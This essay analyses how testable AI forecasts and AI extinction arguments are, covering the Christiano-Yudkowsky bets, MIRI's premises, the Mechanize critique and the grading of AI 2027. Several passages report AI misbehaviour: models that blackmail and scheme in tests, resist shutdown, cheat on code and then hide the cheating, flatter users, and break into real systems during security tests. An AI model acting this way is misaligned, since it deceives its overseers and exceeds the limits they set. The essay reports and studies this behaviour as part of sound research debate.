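To get around this, Christiano offered to pay once it looked as though the end would come before four more years of growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that this was unsatisfying. He and Yudkowsky also considered a single year of 10% growth. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own.

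The two possible outcomes would also provide unequal evidence. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which leaves about two in three for the four-year doubling. Yudkowsky didn't state a number, but suppose he gives the doubling 5%. A four-year doubling would then favour Christiano's view by about 13 to 1, or 3.7 bits. A takeoff without one would favour Yudkowsky's by about 3 to 1, or 1.5 bits, but he expects that nobody would survive it.

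Yudkowsky did name events that seemed more likely to him in Christiano's world than in his own. Besides the four-year doubling, he listed ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought the dangerous period would come before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He suggested betting on milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, even though these wouldn't refute anyone's worldview. He wrote, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

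World output is still growing at an ordinary pace in 2026. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for the year. No four-year or eight-year doubling is under way. This is weak evidence about who is right, since both men expect ordinary growth until AI becomes much more powerful.

This evidence will be stronger if AI keeps improving and growth doesn't. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him think he was living in the "Eliezerverse", Christiano mentioned AI that looks very clever but adds little value. He also mentioned slow growth of the AI industry, which has not happened. Yudkowsky said that observers should start to lean weakly towards Christiano's view once spending on a single AI megaproject passed $50 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The plan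 doesn't show that the money will be spent, and data centres serve customers as well as train new models, but by Yudkowsky's standard the announcement is weak evidence for Christiano's view.

### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano wanted bets because he was tired of hearing that people who reason as he does keep being proved wrong. He offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, robotics and the income from coding tools, and told Yudkowsky to choose the topic. Yudkowsky mostly declined. He said they would both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so they would usually give the same answer.

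Christiano and colleagues kept running into this problem. Christiano responded that if the two methods agree about everything before the end, neither he nor Yudkowsky can claim a better track record. This seems right.

Yudkowsky expects surprises but doesn't know where they will come, so he could not have said in 2015 that Go would break its trend. He could still bet on how many trends will break. Christiano proposed something similar, in which Yudkowsky would give each of several surprises a 20% chance and Christiano would give each 5%, but they never agreed on a list. With five independent questions, Christiano gains about 1.2 bits if there are no surprises, and Yudkowsky gains about 1 bit if there is exactly one. With twenty independent questions and no surprises, Christiano gains about 5 bits.

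Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried to find a bet about model design. Yudkowsky expected that a model with real understanding would need a major new idea, while Christiano thought that bigger versions of existing models, with modest changes, would probably be enough. Christiano listed some possible changes, and Yudkowsky rated each as large or small. Christiano observed that, by those ratings, the field was already making large changes more than once a year, so they still had no measure on which their predictions differed.

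Christiano made some forecasts anyway, and two of them have gone badly. He expected competitors to catch up with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and end its huge profit margins. He also expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use the chipmaker TSMC for comparison. Nvidia's market value rose about tenfold, passing $5 trillion in October 2025, and far outgrew TSMC's. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a lasting lead sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish". The failure weakens Christiano's assumption that heavy investment quickly erodes a leader's advantage.

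The other forecast was about Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would make it at most about $160 million by 2025. In late 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Christiano was right that such tools would become steadily more valuable, but he greatly underestimated how fast.

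Yudkowsky can't take much credit for either miss. He made no counter-forecast about Nvidia, and he said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding models stagnated for five years or every programmer was using them in two years.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear disagreement, which was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gold usually requires solving five of the six problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI did this in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at around 1%, then 2%, and gave less than 4% for it happening by the end of 2025.

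Christiano then looked up recent problems and medal thresholds. He realised that an AI might get a lucky year with several problems that suit machines, so he raised his estimate for gold to 8%. He left his estimate for solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky did less research. He heard that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, and doubled that figure.

In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. No money was at stake. The table shows how each result would shift the views of an observer who had trusted both men equally.

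| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Evidence | Observer's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit for Yudkowsky | 67% Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 0.13 bits for Christiano | 52% Christiano |

The likelihood ratio was 2 for a gold (16 divided by 8) and about 1.095 for no gold (92 divided by 84). Both men thought gold unlikely, so both expected to learn almost nothing. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, a bet like this would give him an average of 0.05 bits of evidence for his view, and he would have needed about two hundred of them to gain ten bits.

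Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his estimate so that he would get more credit if he won. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%, though he would have earned two bits at 32%. A reader who posted an estimate of 30% would have gained almost one bit on Yudkowsky and nearly two on Christiano.

Yudkowsky won his bit in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

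Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. A DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but that year the third problem counted as the hardest, because his rule substituted it whenever the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics. So the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not occur. This doesn't show that he forecast better than Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it.

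Before anyone knew the outcome, Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He didn't say what he would conclude from a failure, but that can be calculated, because his probability before the result must equal the average of his possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely he thought each result was. The last column shows the calculated values.

| Belief | Before | After a gold medal | Implied, after no gold medal |
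|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| Hard (sudden) takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% |

He added that he would become more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suspect that his own error bars were too narrow. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction, but by less. That is what happened, so by his own terms, his takeoff estimate should be between 30% and 50%.

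Few people in this debate have committed themselves to a bet like that. But Christiano thought it tested very little. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and both men were optimistic about similar methods for it. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving mattered little to the economy. Companies had also invested little in it, so a jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

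These reasons are hard to reconcile with Christiano's plan to raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, an update of about 1.2 bits, slightly more than he offered Yudkowsky. If the result hardly bears on smooth progress, it shouldn't change that probability so much. He may have meant that a surprise this large would shake his confidence in his whole picture of AI. A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility was far too much, since each man had put in only a few hours' thought. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

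Another reader wrote that by the time the market resolved, they had "lost track" of which underlying models had produced the disagreement. The medal showed that AI was improving at mathematics faster than either man had thought likely. It gave Yudkowsky a modest advantage as a forecaster, but it was not direct evidence that a takeoff will be sudden.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Evidence about AI research bears on the dispute more directly. Christiano considers how long a given AI would take to "foom" without human help. He expects this time to shrink smoothly, perhaps halving each year, so an AI that needed two years would exist well before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower AI would come first but disagrees about the gap between them. He thinks most systems would never foom, however long they ran, and that the first one able to do so might do it very quickly.

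He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases on average 0.5 more, one neutron leads to a total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Above 1 the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. A gradual change in the reactor's design can therefore change its output drastically. By analogy, he guessed in 2021 that AI would go from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month, or even an hour.

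AI now contributes to its own development without causing a sudden takeoff. An estimate from 2026 is that it speeds up research at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. Christiano's view requires a stage like this, and Yudkowsky's permits one. But if today's AI counts as mediocre at self-improvement, Yudkowsky's guess of a month was much too short. He could reply that these systems lack the ability that matters, so the month has not begun. That reply is testable only if he says what they lack before someone builds a system that has it.

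The speed-up so far doesn't show what comes next, because a chain reaction also builds up gradually below the threshold. The time between a doubling of research speed and a tenfold increase would be much better evidence. Even in Christiano's smooth takeoff, progress is fast at that point. He described AI's output doubling once a year until AI takes over the research, then after six months, then three, and so on, so all the later doublings would fit within one year. If the tenfold speed-up came within days of the doubling, Yudkowsky would have been right about the threshold. If it took a year or more, Christiano's picture would look much better.

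One of Christiano's forecasts already looks doubtful. He said that automated researchers would not be able to do 2020-style machine-learning experiments without human input until world output had doubled within a four-year period. In 2025 the company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist system had devised and run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. The system meets only a modest definition of "automated researcher", and people still chose the broad topic and which papers to submit.

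Christiano had allowed for such systems to appear at the start of the four-year doubling. But if that doubling began in 2025, with growth of about 3% in each of the first two years, output would have to grow by roughly 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to double in four years. If it doesn't, Christiano will have underestimated how far AI research can advance before the economy responds. Yudkowsky thought it could advance a long way first, and Christiano found that part of his view the hardest to believe.

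## Whether the argument for human extinction can be tested

Yudkowsky could be wrong about how suddenly AI will take off and still be right that it will kill everyone. He and Soares argue for that conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some parts of their argument yield predictions about the AI people use today, while others yield almost none, so critics go too far when they say that no observation could count against it.

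### Four premises

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, gives a shorter version of the case in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025). The argument has four main premises:

1. Training does not fix what an AI wants. Developers can reward only behaviour, and many different sets of wants would produce the behaviour they reward.
2. The AI's wants diverge from people's as it gains power. Wants that led to helpful behaviour during training lead somewhere else once the AI has new options.
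3. There is no second try. Developers can learn from mistakes only while AI is too weak to overpower people.
4. A superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity.

If all four are true, a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of using the planet for something else. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon.

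"Wants" here means only that a system keeps steering towards some result, as the chess program Stockfish steers towards checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares support the first two premises by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and those people liked sugar, fat and sex. These tastes served reproduction until people invented junk food and birth control. For the fourth premise, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week.

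The premises differ in what they imply about AI that already exists.

| Premise | What it implies about today's AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not fix what an AI wants | Good behaviour often breaks down in situations unlike the training | Training in one kind of situation reliably governs behaviour in very different ones |
| Its wants diverge from people's as it gains power | More capable and independent models misbehave in more serious ways | Serious misbehaviour keeps falling as models gain ability and freedom |
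| There is no second try | Very little | Developers correct a hostile AI that could have overpowered them |
| A superintelligence would win | Almost nothing outside games such as chess | People defeat a hostile superintelligence |

Nobody can observe the last two outcomes in the right-hand column until AI is far more powerful. The first two could be observed now.

MIRI also predicts that, in the years in between, AI that can complete longer tasks will pursue its objectives more stubbornly, because long tasks repeatedly run into obstacles. It cites OpenAI's o1 as an early example, which planned further ahead than its predecessors and gave up less easily. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

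Some people accept the first premise but doubt that disaster follows. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use, even in situations unlike its training. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks relying on such an AI would be extremely dangerous.

### The charge

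Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, and they say critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Their first complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted very little in advance. They say the two men didn't foresee language models, or that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. They add that each time something unexpected happened, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for it.

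*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also contains little that readers can score. One of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction". That caveat is sensible for such a detailed story, but it means readers can't grade the book as they can grade *AI 2027*.

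The second complaint is about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about what it wants, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

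The coworker seems harmless mainly because people know so much about coworkers. Millions of people have eaten cookies at work without being poisoned, so poisoning is very unlikely even before anyone examines the cookies. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about how likely a hostile one is to begin with. The example also leaves out the AI's training. If an office fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, bringing them would be little evidence of generosity, though it still wouldn't be a reason to suspect poison.

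Behaviour that nobody trained for is better evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and that they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K., a forum user who annotated their essay, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying. If that is right, the lack of plots is almost as likely if AI is unfriendly as if it is friendly. But the same reasoning also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, unless they can explain why bad behaviour in today's AI is stronger evidence than good behaviour.

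### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from current systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list six cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Nine out of ten models in an invented scenario showed willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
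- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions, and some of those users became suicidal.

They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail.

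Both sides can be right, because they are comparing different theories. Suppose a list like this had an 80% chance of appearing if AI has alien drives, the same chance if it has human drives, and a 20% chance if it is easy to make AI nice. The list would favour each of the first two theories over the third by 4 to 1, but it wouldn't distinguish between alien and human drives. Models learn from human writing, so their misbehaviour will tend to look human whatever causes it.

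Yudkowsky and Soares's page also describes behaviour that looks less human. Models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models admired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These examples fit "human drives" less well, but such habits don't necessarily mean that the models have strange goals.

Even if AI had human drives, that wouldn't be very reassuring. S.K. remarks that aligning such an AI could be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought that even a superintelligent human would probably be a disaster for everyone who didn't share that person's preferences. Barnett and his co-authors respond that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, so they should also accept a superintelligent AI that is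 morally similar to people. That response is weaker if there is only one such AI, or many copies of it, because enhanced people would have different aims and could restrain each other.

### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky's best-known answer to the charge that the argument can't be tested is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. For example, we can predict that Stockfish will beat a human champion even though we can't predict its next ten moves.

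This does happen. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which second it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion (1 in 2⁶⁰). People can be this sure only because physicists have measured how fast many such atoms decay. The half-life also implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which anyone can check. Similarly, people trust Stockfish because it has won so many games, and they can watch its position improve long before checkmate.

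A good theory of how AI development ends usually predicts something about what happens before then, though it needn't predict everything. Yudkowsky can reasonably decline to predict which company will build the first superintelligence or what it will do. But his first premise is about training, so it is harder for him to justify not predicting how well training should work in the meantime.

His defenders also say the view has already passed a test, because MIRI expected very powerful AI when most people thought it was centuries away or impossible. As in the example of the burning room, this counts only against the people who doubted that such AI was coming. Some futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil, had predicted powerful AI without predicting doom.

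MIRI's supporters sometimes credit it with foreseeing that AI would find loopholes in its instructions. Another reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects that researchers knew this before MIRI existed. In the 1998 paper *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards. By Lakatos's standard, a programme gets little credit for predicting more of what its field has already seen.

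The last reply is that the decisive observation would come too late. MIRI compares testing a weak AI to watching someone play a board game to see whether they would abuse power. The player knows they are being watched and has no real power to abuse. MIRI says a theory about what AI does when it could take over can be tested only once. This is a good reason not to demand proof of the third and fourth premises, but it doesn't apply to the first two. Some readers of the Mechanize essay also defend the argument as a matter of logic, which doesn't need experiments. Logic can justify confidence in a conclusion if we are confident in the premises, but whether training fixes what an AI wants depends on how training works, which experiments can help show.

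### What would refute the critics?

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. This view is also hard to test. If a problem persists, they can say that a later version will fix it. If AI kills everyone, that would refute them, but nobody would be alive to see it. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet about the pace of AI, with a deadline, but their essay includes no such test for safety.

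Their view makes at least two testable predictions. Dangerous tendencies should appear early, in forms that people survive, and fixes made in weaker systems should keep working in stronger ones. As evidence, they say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and patching problems. But GPT-1 only continued whatever text it received, and much of the improvement came from OpenAI beginning to train its models to follow instructions.

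Claude Opus 4 is a better example. An early version schemed and deceived more than any model that outside testers had examined before. Anthropic judged that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market, so iteration removed most of the problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares quote another passage from Anthropic's report, in which the company wrote that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare in the final version but still more common than in earlier models. They also cite a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on code. It apologised, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot, so someone counting complaints could mistake the change for a fix.

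The two sides also disagree about whether there will be a sharp line between AI that is too weak to be dangerous and AI that is too strong to correct. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that position, which would give people a chance to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their owners once they are grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether raising dragons slowly would help, since dragons don't exist.

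A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the critics' point more carefully, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show that a fix will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why this change would matter. A reader of *The Problem* thought the whole case depends on a very fast takeoff, and raised the possibility of a three-year window in which people could work with AI of nearly human ability. How much such a window would improve safety may be a crux for both sides.

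More time before AI could overpower people gives them more chances to correct mistakes, but AI still has to stay safe afterwards. If ten generations of AI follow that point, and each independently has a 99% chance of staying safe, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, it is about 60%.

### What did MIRI say about human values?

A long-running argument about MIRI's record shows how vague wording can make a prediction impossible to score. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device blows up the building, which throws her body clear. Yudkowsky was arguing that a short instruction leaves out most of what people care about.

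In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argued that GPT-4 had largely solved this problem. GPT-4 identifies the explosion as a terrible outcome, so in his view developers now have a machine that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He thought MIRI's older writing had treated building such a machine as a hard part of alignment, so MIRI should have become more optimistic. He stressed that he was not claiming MIRI had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

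MIRI's researchers replied that the hard part had always been getting AI to care. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had published an essay titled *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that it was about how complicated human values are, and so about how much developers would have to get an AI to want, not about what a superintelligence could understand.

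At least three claims are involved here:

- A superintelligence will not understand what people value. MIRI didn't believe this, as Bensinger's title makes clear.
- Nobody will have a machine that judges outcomes about as well as a person until AI is already dangerous. GPT-4 counts strongly against this.
- A machine that judges outcomes well may not act on its judgements. GPT-4's success doesn't touch this claim, and chatbots that condemn feeding a user's delusions and then do it anyway provide some support.

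Barnett thinks MIRI's older work relied on the second claim, while MIRI defends the third. The 2007 essay can't settle this disagreement, because it specifies no date or level of ability. Nobody recorded beforehand what MIRI would have said if GPT-4 had been very bad at judging outcomes. If MIRI's researchers would have counted that as support for their view, then GPT-4's success has to count at least slightly against it.

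People still make different versions of the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its reconstruction with the difficulty of saying what people want. Its example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. MIRI accepts that this problem is unsolved but now considers it less fundamental than getting any chosen goal into an AI at all. GPT-4's grasp of human values is stronger evidence against the Midas version than against MIRI's.

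### Yudkowsky's track record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed some of Yudkowsky's older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Two of them, which he called fairly clear-cut examples, gave dates and failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

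Garfinkel called his other examples more disputable. They include Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in a sudden jump, within one project and without much computing power. The prediction about computing power looks wrong, since today's AI takes enormous data centres. The other predictions are hard to judge because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities and can say that the jump hasn't happened yet.

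Garfinkel said that he had picked forecasts that showed overconfidence and wasn't offering a balanced record. Long before his review, Yudkowsky had disowned what he wrote in 2001 and earlier, so he didn't do it to escape this criticism. The two failed forecasts don't refute any of the four premises. But Yudkowsky reached those dramatic conclusions about technology mostly by theoretical argument and was badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt a figure like 99.5% when he reaches it in a similar way.

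### Evidence from 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these four cases.

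MIRI had predicted in 2025 that more capable AI would push past obstacles to reach its objectives, and these models did. But they were pursuing tasks people had given them, so the incidents are poor evidence of alien wants. MIRI had also predicted that AI would get better at deceiving the people who test it, which these cases don't show. Barnett and colleagues had said the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, such as AI that games its tasks. This kind of recklessness fits that description fairly well, and people found the problem and survived it. If such incidents had a 60% chance under MIRI's view and a 40% chance under the critics' view, they would provide about 0.6 bits of evidence for MIRI's view.

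Two other findings bear more directly on whether training determines what an AI wants. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice yourself. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

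The first result counts against a strong version of the first premise, that training teaches only surface behaviour. The second counts against the view of Barnett and colleagues, who wrote, "You do get what you train for." They had argued that training should give developers much closer control than evolution has, because training adjusts every connection in a network while evolution can adjust only the genome. In this experiment, the most direct training improved test scores but not behaviour elsewhere.

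Yudkowsky and Soares had already responded to an earlier experiment in which good behaviours seemed to go together. They wrote in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a language model can swap one persona for another, so what matters is the machinery that chooses the persona. They could say the same about Kutasov's result, but this would be an ad hoc repair unless they also said what a model with good machinery would do differently.

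In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports a moderate version of the first premise. The admission is more credible because Lindsey works for a company that would like its training to succeed, but "often" is imprecise. The two Anthropic publications are compatible, because some methods can generalize well while most don't. They don't show that training never shapes what an AI wants, or that it reliably does.

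### Predictions both sides could sign

The two sides could learn more from the next few years if they agreed on some tests now. The four below would bear on the first two premises and on the critics' faith in iteration.

| Test | Yudkowsky and Soares's view suggests | Barnett and colleagues' view suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model in some situations, then test it in very different ones that its developers haven't seen | Good behaviour usually breaks down | Good behaviour usually carries over |
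| List ten kinds of misbehaviour, fix them, and let outsiders look for them in the next three generations | Most return, perhaps in forms that are harder to spot | Most stay fixed |
| Compare how models behave when they suspect a test and when they don't | The gap widens as models become more capable | The gap stays small or shrinks |
| Give people and models the same dilemmas, and ask judges who don't know which is which to compare their reasons | Models' reasons look increasingly strange | Models' reasons look much like people's |

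Neither side has agreed to these, and each might want to change the details. They would also need to replace words such as "most" and "small" with numbers, assign probabilities, and choose someone to judge the results. Otherwise the losing side could dispute the wording, as happened with the 2007 essay.

The tests would also have to rule out confusion. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and said that researchers had long predicted this. Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind found that the models had mostly been confused about which instruction took priority, and that they stopped resisting once the instructions were clear.

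Even a few good tests could matter to someone who is nearly certain. If the argument depends on the first premise, a person who is 99.5% sure of the conclusion must be at least that sure of the premise, or hold odds of at least 199 to 1. From 199 to 1, five independent results that were each twice as likely if the premise is false would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Someone who thinks a superintelligence with human drives would be just as deadly could remain more confident of extinction, but that is a different argument and would need different tests.

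## AI 2027 as a scored forecast

Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant *AI 2027* as a prediction, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable. *AI 2027* gives many dates and figures, so readers could start checking it within months.

It makes more sense to grade AI 2027 one detail at a time than as a whole, because such a long story is unlikely to come true in every detail. The grades should show how far off each detail is and in which direction.

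The scenario's core claim is that once AI can do most AI research, progress will speed up enormously and lead to superintelligence within a year or so. The dates, benchmark scores, revenue figures and OpenBrain's large lead over its competitors are auxiliary assumptions. Most of the predictions for 2025 could therefore have failed without refuting the core claim. The exception is the prediction about "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research.

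There is good evidence that the dates were never part of the core. When the scenario came out, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that other members of the team had later medians. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. The team expected a somewhat slower world, so that outcome doesn't count against their views and supports them only a little.

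### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes the following five years one at a time. The AI Futures Project, which he now runs, says on its website that the forecast "held up well".

That is fair about the technology. He foresaw heavy spending on bigger models and a wave of excitement about chatbots. He was sometimes too cautious, as when he expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta announced a strong Diplomacy program in 2022. His predictions about social effects were less accurate. He expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful, but has since acknowledged that it hasn't been as effective as he feared.

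Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 scenario. The earlier scenario extended ordinary trends, while *AI 2027* does this for about two years and then depicts an intelligence explosion. His earlier success is good evidence that he can extend trends, but weak evidence about what happens when AI takes over research.

### The February 2026 grading

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The table shows some of the graded predictions.

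| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide and reported the lower number first. In July 2026 they added that preliminary new data suggested about 75%.

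The worst miss in the table is on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was already 72% when the scenario was written, so models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on the benchmark. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%. They predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, whereas *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was close.

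Comparisons like these are more informative than the 65% figure, which doesn't show whether anyone else did better. The rival camps expected much the same in the near term, so most of the scenario's early successes aren't evidence for it over "AI as normal technology".

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the time-horizon forecast against two trajectories and reported both results. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for what they told the public, and 1.04 is fairer for their model.

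AI's contribution to research, or uplift, had grown at only about 17% of the predicted pace, which looks very bad for AI 2027's core claim. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they had overestimated uplift at the start, and that by the end of 2025 it had reached about the level they had originally assumed for early that year. If so, uplift grew roughly as fast as they predicted, but from a lower starting point. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on their own revised guess about a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

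They also wrote that the race between American companies was closer than they had predicted. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, while the real leaders were at most about two months apart. This is weak evidence for Hanson's expectation that no company would keep a large lead.

### What self-grading can hide

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have to decide how to score the ones without numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their prediction about bioweapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protections, and another grader might have given the prediction half credit.

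The team also chooses which predictions to include. In August 2026 it raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had removed older predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which would remove the SWE-bench miss. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the rise from 65% is not a like-for-like improvement because the two estimates use different sets of predictions.

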